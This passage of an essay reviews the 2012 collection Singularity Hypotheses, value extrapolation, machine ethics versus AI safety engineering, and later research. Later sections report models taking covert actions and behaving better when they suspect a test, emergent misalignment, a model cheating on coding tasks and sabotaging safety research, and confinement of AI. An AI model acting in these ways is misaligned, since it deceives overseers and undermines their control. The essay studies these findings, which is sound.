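Their first example comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, by Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005). The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 percent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 percent counting what they said in an interview afterwards. Many explained a choice they had not made, so that someone who had picked a blond woman might say he chose her for her dark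 hair.

Muehlhauser and Helm say that the participants were men, but 70 of the 120 were women. They also describe people who chose a solemn face and then said they chose it because they liked her smile. This appears to reverse an example in which a participant, handed the solemn face, mentioned a smile. Johansson and colleagues count that as a truthful report, because the participant was remembering the face they had actually chosen.

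A later experiment raises a more serious doubt. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, which swapped their choice eight times. Participants mentioned 56 percent of the swaps immediately, but identified 84 percent when later asked to pick out the swapped pairs. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap during the experiment, nine said they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight admitted making up reasons for pictures they had not chosen.

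The later study shows that someone can give a false reason for a choice while knowing what he prefers. It doesn't prove that most participants in 2005 were just being polite, because the swaps were probably easier to notice on a screen than in a card trick.

Muehlhauser and Helm also describe a split-brain patient, a person whose brain hemispheres are no longer connected. Researchers showed the command "walk" to his right hemisphere, and he got up. When they asked why, he used his left hemisphere, which had not received the command, to answer that he wanted a drink from the fridge. The case shows that a person can sincerely invent a reason, but not how often people with connected hemispheres do so.

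The evidence about moral judgment is weaker. Muehlhauser and Helm write that freshly baked bread, fart spray too faint to notice consciously and a feeling of cleanliness all significantly affect moral judgment. For the bread, they seem to rely on a study of pleasant fragrances that, judging by its title, measured helpfulness and task performance rather than moral judgment. For the spray, they cite a 2008 paper by Schnall, Haidt and colleagues. *Disgust as embodied moral judgment* found that disgust, including disgust at a bad smell, could make people's moral judgments harsher.

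This effect has not held up well. Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 studies and found a small average effect of 0.11 standard deviations. It fell to −0.01 when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones. *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments* found no direct effect in two samples totaling 1,412 people.

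Studies conflict on whether cleanliness makes moral judgments harsher or milder. The one that Muehlhauser and Helm cite found harsher judgments, while a 2008 study by Schnall and others found milder ones. Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, failed to reproduce the 2008 result. Schnall replied in *Clean Data* that the participants in that replication had judged almost everything so severely that the effect could not show up. FORRT's *With a Clean Conscience* lists both successful and failed attempts to repeat the 2008 study.

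Values could be complicated even if smells don't influence them. Muehlhauser and Helm have better evidence that values are complicated in research on how the brain assigns value. The brain has a habit-based system, which favors whatever brought reward before, and a goal-based system, which favors actions according to the results a person expects. Someone whose office has moved may drive to the old building out of habit while wanting to reach the new one. The value the brain gives an object also seems to depend on a changing reference point, such as whether the person is looking at it or believes they own it.

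### Value extrapolation

If people's current values are partly accidental, perhaps a machine should not serve them exactly as they are. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend value extrapolation, which means working out what people would want if they were better informed and had reflected, and giving a machine those values. They start from the fact that people have desires about their desires, as when Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't. A person might keep adjusting particular preferences and general principles until they no longer conflicted, a state philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

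The version they discuss is Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he proposed in 2004 as a goal for the first AI able to improve itself into a superintelligence. He describes it as what humanity would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be and had matured further together. The machine would rely only on the wishes that converge under this process.

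Using extrapolated values would avoid some of the failures above. It would allow for moral progress instead of fixing the values of one moment, and reflection might remove the inconsistencies that could lead a machine to rewire people. Muehlhauser and Helm also hope that extrapolated values would be simpler and that different people's values would become more alike. They imagine a Christian and a Muslim who both learn that neither of their gods exists and so no longer disagree about which one to worship.

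The example assumes both religions are false, and removes only a disagreement about facts. Two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about how much liberty to give up for equality. Reflection can also make values more complicated, as when someone discovers exceptions to a principle that once seemed obvious.

Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge open questions about whose values the process should include, whether a computer could carry it out without doing unacceptable harm, whether the machine would keep the resulting values as it improved itself, and how much damage a small error would do. They also ask which procedure to use and why. That may be the hardest question, because any procedure has to define what makes one version of a person better than another, and that definition is already a value judgment.

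One reader of the draft of Muehlhauser and Helm's "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", which Muehlhauser posted online, complained that it spent a long time on the problem and very little on solutions. The published chapter does suggest one concrete step. Economists have struggled to derive a consistent utility function (a numerical score for every outcome) from people's choices because those choices are inconsistent. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that a consistent function may be hidden in the goal-based system, and that habit often overrules it.

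Suppose a man buys tea on seven days and coffee on three. An existing method treats inconsistent choices as random errors, so it would probably infer that he prefers tea. But if brain research indicated that he bought tea out of habit and coffee only when he stopped to think, the method proposed in the chapter would infer that he prefers coffee.

They call this a preliminary step, and their evidence gives some reason for doubt. People's reference points shift with attention and ownership, and if these shifts also affect the goal-based system, its values will be inconsistent too. People also deliberately pursue aims, such as revenge, that they would reject on reflection.

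Researchers would then have to combine the utility functions of different people. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options can satisfy a few modest conditions all at once. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm reply that this is a severe problem only if preferences are just rankings, and that the brain also encodes how strong they are. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that knowing the strength of each person's preferences doesn't solve the problem unless one can compare it between people. Muehlhauser and Helm list such comparisons among the difficulties of designing a machine's goals.

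### Whose values, and who decides

In his commentary, the philosopher Jordi Vallverdú accepts the word "superoptimizer" but none of the chapter's ideas about ethics. He argues that every community has its own moral code, resting on basic concepts that reason can't settle. In his view, researchers could find a minimal set of shared rules, average people's values or invent a new ethics, but they couldn't discover "true values", because there are none. He also argues that a creature's body shapes its feelings and therefore its ethics, so superoptimizers with different bodies and minds would have their own ethics.

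The first objection only partly applies, because Muehlhauser and Helm expressly decline to say whether moral truths exist, and extrapolation is about what people would want, which can have an answer even if nothing is right or wrong in itself. But if Vallverdú is right that communities start from different basic concepts, their values may not converge however long they reflect. The machine would then have few shared wishes to act on, or its designers would have to choose between communities. His point about bodies supports the chapter's worry more than it undermines it, since it is another reason not to expect a machine to share human values by default.

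Hanson accused Muehlhauser and Salamon of "value totalitarianism", and the charge also applies to this chapter. He compares complete control over successors' values to brainwashing children so thoroughly that they can no longer question what they learned. Value extrapolation is a partial answer because it lets conclusions change, but the people who chose the extrapolation procedure would still have enormous influence over everyone who came later.

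Hanson also doubts that the plan is feasible. For it to work, AI with a transparent design would have to be an early and efficient kind of AI, and either every team would have to agree to use good values or the first successful team would have to stop all the others.

### What language models change

So far the first of these conditions has not been met. The leading systems are language models, whose workings are largely opaque and which have no separate place for a designer to write a goal. But they learn a great deal about human values from text. In 1982 I. J. Good imagined a similar machine, which would study discussions of ethics and many examples of behavior that people called ethical, and work out general principles from them. Muehlhauser and Helm quote this passage in a footnote, but they considered such learning unsafe for a superoptimizer.

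Language models are much less literal than the Golem Genie. A current model can explain, without a formal definition of suffering, why killing everyone would be a terrible way to end it. In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on the forum LessWrong that this ability counted against the older arguments. As he read them, Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had thought it very hard to write a function that judges outcomes about as well as a person does. He argued that GPT-4 was close to being such a function.

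Yudkowsky and his colleague Rob Bensinger replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it care about them. Barnett answered that he meant understanding that developers could access. They could now ask a model for its moral judgments and use the answers to guide other systems.

Barnett seems right that specification has become easier, at least for ordinary situations. Muehlhauser and Helm did not anticipate a machine that could interpret vague moral language this well. But a superoptimizer would search for the highest-scoring outcome, and might find a strange one that the model had scored wrongly. A machine also might not act on a good specification, as when a superoptimizer understands its rules and deletes them.

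Developers have tried to close this gap by training models on written principles. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported training OpenAI's o3 model to reason about principles that forbid covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. However, the trained model also wrote more often that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that models behave better when they treat a situation as a test. Part of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

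In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic mostly explains its reasons and asks for good judgment, reserving absolute prohibitions for a few extreme cases. It warns that rigidly training a model to follow a narrow rule could teach it a broader lesson. For example, a model trained to always recommend professional help, even when this doesn't serve the user, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user.

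Experiments had already shown that narrow training can have broad effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, including that AI should enslave humans, to about 20 percent of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The original model gave no such answers to these questions. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reports rates as high as 50 percent.

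The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so it apparently depended on the deception as well as the code.

Yudkowsky had not expected the result, and called it "possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far". It suggested to him that training had linked many good things together, even writing secure code and wishing people well. If so, strengthening one might strengthen the others. Researchers at OpenAI later found that a few hundred examples of good behavior were enough to reverse the effect. But bad behavior can spread through the same links. Training on the insecure code had changed how the model acted, presumably without removing its knowledge of what people consider wrong.

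In November 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reward-based training. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also tried to sabotage research on AI safety. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave in other ways.

The British cheating tests also showed a gap between knowing a rule and following it. Better-written rules would probably not have stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, which went ahead despite stating concerns.

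## How later AI safety research used these chapters

In 2012, most work on the dangers of superintelligent machines came from a small group. Muehlhauser, Salamon, Helm and Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, and Fox was a research associate there. They published much of their work only online. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), a long survey of the field, lists eight works by Yudkowsky, seven of which it can cite only by web address.

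In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, an article for the philosophy journal *Topoi*, Yampolskiy and Fox complained that only a handful of philosophers had considered the ethics of machines at or above the human level, and mostly in connection with science fiction. They called for specialized, peer-reviewed journals and conferences. *Singularity Hypotheses*, a peer-reviewed book from Springer, was a step in that direction.

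The editors also included, in Part IV, a report by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, who chaired a panel on the long-term future of AI for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main American society of AI researchers. The panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and about people losing control of machines on a large scale, but it saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. The report is followed by comments from Arel and from Vernor Vinge, the novelist and computer scientist who popularized the idea of the singularity.

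Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the panel's original 2009 report as evidence that mainstream academics did not consider AGI a serious threat, and infer that governments were unlikely to regulate it soon. The report seems to be reasonable evidence of opinion at the time, but it is much weaker evidence about the risk itself, since they also note that experts have a terrible record of predicting AGI.

### Reviews of the book

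The book's publicity site has two endorsements. *Review by Marcin Miłkowski* (2013) calls the volume "indispensable" because nobody can build a theory of the subject before discussing the assumptions behind it. *Review by Terry Winograd* (2016) recommends it to AI researchers and the general public. Neither is very informative, because publicity sites don't usually print unfavorable opinions.

A. P. Nazaretyan reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses* for the journal *Minds and Machines* in 2014. The four-page review cites two works, Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and Nazaretyan's own book on global forecasting. It gave philosophers of AI a chance to hear of the collection, but neither cited work would have led them to the research on AI risk.

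The most specific criticism came from an August 2013 review of the book on the blog *Bayesian Investor*. The reviewer found the papers of "widely varying quality", with some fairly good discussions of what ethics to build into a machine. The reviewer pointed out that Arel, who would limit a machine's computing resources, doesn't say how to stop the machine from handing its thinking over to other systems. The reviewer also asked why Arel wants people to fear AGI less if the danger is real.

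The reviewer was not very worried by Miller's argument about investors, because a company might keep an AGI project quiet, and small investors who did hear of it could not tell a project that would end the world from one that would make some people rich. The point about secrecy has aged badly, since leading AI companies now advertise their ambitions and warn the public about them. The point about small investors still seems right, but it offers little reassurance, because investors who can't tell the two kinds of project apart won't avoid the dangerous one.

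### What the 2015 survey took from the chapters

Sotala and Yampolskiy rely most on Muehlhauser and Helm's "The Singularity and Machine Ethics". They cite it for the claim that every moral theory proposed so far would have undesirable consequences if a superintelligent machine put it into practice, for psychological evidence that human values are complex, and in support of extrapolating people's values. Much of the survey's argument depends on these claims. Sotala and Yampolskiy reject many proposals for safe AGI because the proposals don't capture the complexity of human values, and conclude that value learning, in which a machine learns what people value, would be the most reliable approach in the long run if anyone could make it work.

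They cite Muehlhauser and Salamon on the difficulty of predicting AGI, the advantages of machines over brains and the possibility of an intelligence explosion. They also quote the chapter's definition of "differential intellectual progress" as prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it.

The survey cites Omohundro's chapter for Safe-AI Scaffolding and for the prediction that machines will modify themselves to behave more like rational economic agents. But it mainly cites his 2007 and 2008 papers for his best-known idea, the instrumental drives, which he had published about four years before the 2012 book.

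Several other ideas from the book appear in the survey with a different source:

- Yudkowsky's distinction between building the wrong thing and building something that doesn't work as intended comes from an earlier essay of his, in the Oxford collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses* is not in the reference list.
- Miller's warning that competing developers will each take more risks comes from his own book, *Singularity Rising*.
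- Hanson's comparison between machines and younger generations comes from a 2012 journal article, not from his commentary.

The survey does not cite Arel's chapter. More surprisingly, it also omits "Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model", although Yampolskiy wrote both the chapter and the survey. Yampolskiy and Fox do cite that chapter in the *Topoi* article, together with Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, for the claim that a new mind will resemble ours only if its makers base it on the human model.

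The survey also includes the argument in Muehlhauser and Salamon's footnote about a late, sudden speedup. The argument may not have come from the chapter, though, because Sotala and Yampolskiy connect it to Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing. They write that cutting the human share of the work from 50 percent to 1 percent could make development ninety-nine times faster, but by the footnote's arithmetic it would be only fifty times faster.

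These citations show that the chapters were useful, but not that they had persuaded many outsiders, because the citations came largely from the same circle that wrote the chapters. Sotala worked at MIRI, and the survey's acknowledgments list Muehlhauser for "extensive assistance" and Helm, Fox, Miller, Omohundro and Hanson for comments.

### Machine ethics or safety engineering?

The members of this circle disagreed about what to call their work. Muehlhauser and Helm treated the choice of a superintelligence's values as a problem in machine ethics. Yampolskiy had already given a conference paper subtitled "Why machine ethics is a wrong approach", and the *Topoi* article expands that paper.

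Yampolskiy and Fox complained mainly that most machine ethics papers only argued about which existing school of ethics to put into a machine, and that nearly all of them concerned machines at or below the human level. Even a machine that could perfectly predict people's answers to moral questions might have no motivation to act on them. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines that are stable and safe by design, preferably with a mathematical proof, rather than machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain conclusions.

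Yampolskiy and Fox called the alternative "AI Safety Engineering". One of its methods is to confine a machine and ask it only "safe questions", whose answers people could check without the machine's help. For example, a scientist with two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to test, could ask the machine which to try first. The answer can be a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a wrong answer would delay the cure by three years but not prevent it. They considered confinement a stopgap, because a superintelligence might outwit its guards.

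Their larger goal was a safety mechanism that would still work after a machine had redesigned itself thousands of times. They argued that the machine "must want to cooperate", because a superintelligence could get around any rule imposed from outside, and that each version should be able to prove that the next is safe. They acknowledged that Löb's theorem poses a serious mathematical obstacle. It shows that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so a machine may be unable to prove the safety of a successor that reasons the same way.

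Yampolskiy and Fox's position is much closer to Muehlhauser and Helm's than the talk of a "wrong approach" suggests. Yampolskiy and Fox also reject external constraints and want a goal system that takes all human values into account at once. But engineers can't preserve those values until someone works out what they are, which is the problem Muehlhauser and Helm describe. A proof that a machine will never change its goals would make matters worse if the goals were wrong.

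The disagreement was about who should do the work and what would count as success. Sotala and Yampolskiy described two separate research communities, one concerned with advanced AGI and the other, called machine ethics, with more immediate uses of AI. They called the first "AGI ethics" and mentioned "AI safety engineering" as a possible alternative name. By 2017 they were calling it the "AI risk" community.

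### What researchers were working on by 2018

Researchers later took up parts of this program. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) compares the research agendas of several organizations, including MIRI, DeepMind and OpenAI, and identifies problems that appear on more than one. Value specification, the problem Muehlhauser and Helm addressed, is giving a machine the right goals. Reliability, which Yampolskiy and Fox addressed, is making sure the machine keeps those goals. Corrigibility is building a machine that lets people correct their mistakes, which makes it less important to get the values right the first time.

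Researchers were trying to have machines learn goals from people, and had mostly stopped looking for a moral theory to write down. In one method, a person repeatedly compares two short video clips of a machine's behavior, and the machine learns a reward function from the choices. Using a related approach, researchers taught a program to play the Atari game Bowling with only 15 minutes of human feedback. They hoped to avoid failures like that of a boat-racing program at OpenAI, which went in circles and crashed into obstacles because its reward function didn't quite describe winning the race.

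Learning from people is difficult because, as Muehlhauser and Helm had discussed, people don't always choose what they value. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one can't infer anything about a person's goals from their behavior without assuming something about how they are irrational. Muehlhauser and Helm's suggestion about habit was one such assumption. Later researchers modeled particular human biases for the same purpose, but they didn't necessarily get the idea from the chapter.

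Safety engineering advanced more modestly than Yampolskiy and Fox had hoped. One team verified the behavior of neural networks with 300 units in eight layers, an impressive piece of mathematics but very far from a proof that a superintelligence is safe. Researchers at MIRI developed a theory of reasoning under logical uncertainty that avoids some of the obstacles that arise when a machine reasons about improved versions of itself.

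Yampolskiy and Fox took from Omohundro the claim that a machine will protect its own goals. Everitt and others showed in 2016 that this holds under three assumptions: the machine must judge future outcomes by its present goals, it must be able to predict how changing itself would affect its later behavior, and its goals must not favor such a change. Some common reinforcement learners violate the first or second assumption, so engineers can't assume a machine will keep its goals.

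By 2018, researchers were no longer citing the book for these problems. The extended version of *AGI Safety Literature Review*, published that year, cites none of the chapters in its many pages of references. It cites Omohundro's earlier papers for the instrumental drives. It repeatedly cites *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that discusses many of the same topics, on the difficulty of specifying values and the danger of a machine with the wrong ones.

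Everitt and colleagues are connected to the chapters indirectly. They refer readers to Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, which does cite the chapters, and they cite MIRI's research agenda from *The Technological Singularity*, a 2017 collection that Springer published in the same series, with Miller and Yampolskiy among the editors. Sotala and Yampolskiy also contributed to that collection and again cited Muehlhauser's two chapters and Omohundro's.

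Neither side of the old dispute clearly won. Researchers adopted the language of safety but kept the question about values, which they tried to answer with machine learning. More recently, developers have moved partway back toward machine ethics. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to use good judgment, which is close to the moral deliberation that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted machines to do without.

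### Criticism of the intelligence explosion

The premise that most of the chapters share has continued to attract criticism. Everitt and colleagues summarize objections by the computer scientist Toby Walsh. He argues that speed alone doesn't produce intelligence, since a dog that thought faster would still never beat a decent human at chess. He also argues that growth that looks explosive on one measure of intelligence may look steady on another, and that improvements may become harder to find. Everitt and colleagues consider these arguments "far from conclusive", and cite Bostrom's reply that a machine might think up to a million times faster than a person, and so do more than a thousand years of mental work in a day.

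That reply is strongest for work that needs only thought. In their chapter, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel argue that slow experiments would not be much of an obstacle, because companies complain about a shortage of researchers and not about the slowness of nature. Sotala and Yampolskiy repeat the claim in a footnote. A blogger who reviewed the book had already pointed out that companies have no reason to complain about nature, since complaining doesn't speed it up. The reviewer thought intelligence could still increase a thousandfold over a century, but that experiments would be an important obstacle to its doing so within days or weeks.

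The philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case in "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (2024). An intelligence explosion requires growth to accelerate for a long time, and Thorstad argues that its supporters have not provided nearly enough evidence for such an unusual claim. Good ideas tend to become harder to find. Keeping chip density doubling, for example, came to require 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A single slow step can also hold up a whole process, and huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance.

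Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson took the opposite view in 2025. They used past progress in AI software to argue that the feedback from automating AI research might be strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty.

A simple example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a machine takes a year to double its research ability, and each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. Because the machine is now twice as fast, the second doubling takes nine months, and later ones are shorter still. Without some other limit, infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. But if each doubling takes three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and progress keeps slowing. Thorstad's evidence that ideas get harder to find is compatible with both cases.

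Sotala and Yampolskiy also describe a gradual route to the risk that doesn't require an intelligence explosion. People hand over more and more decisions to machines because the machines do the work better or more cheaply. The machines would become harder to replace over time, even if they no longer did what people wanted.
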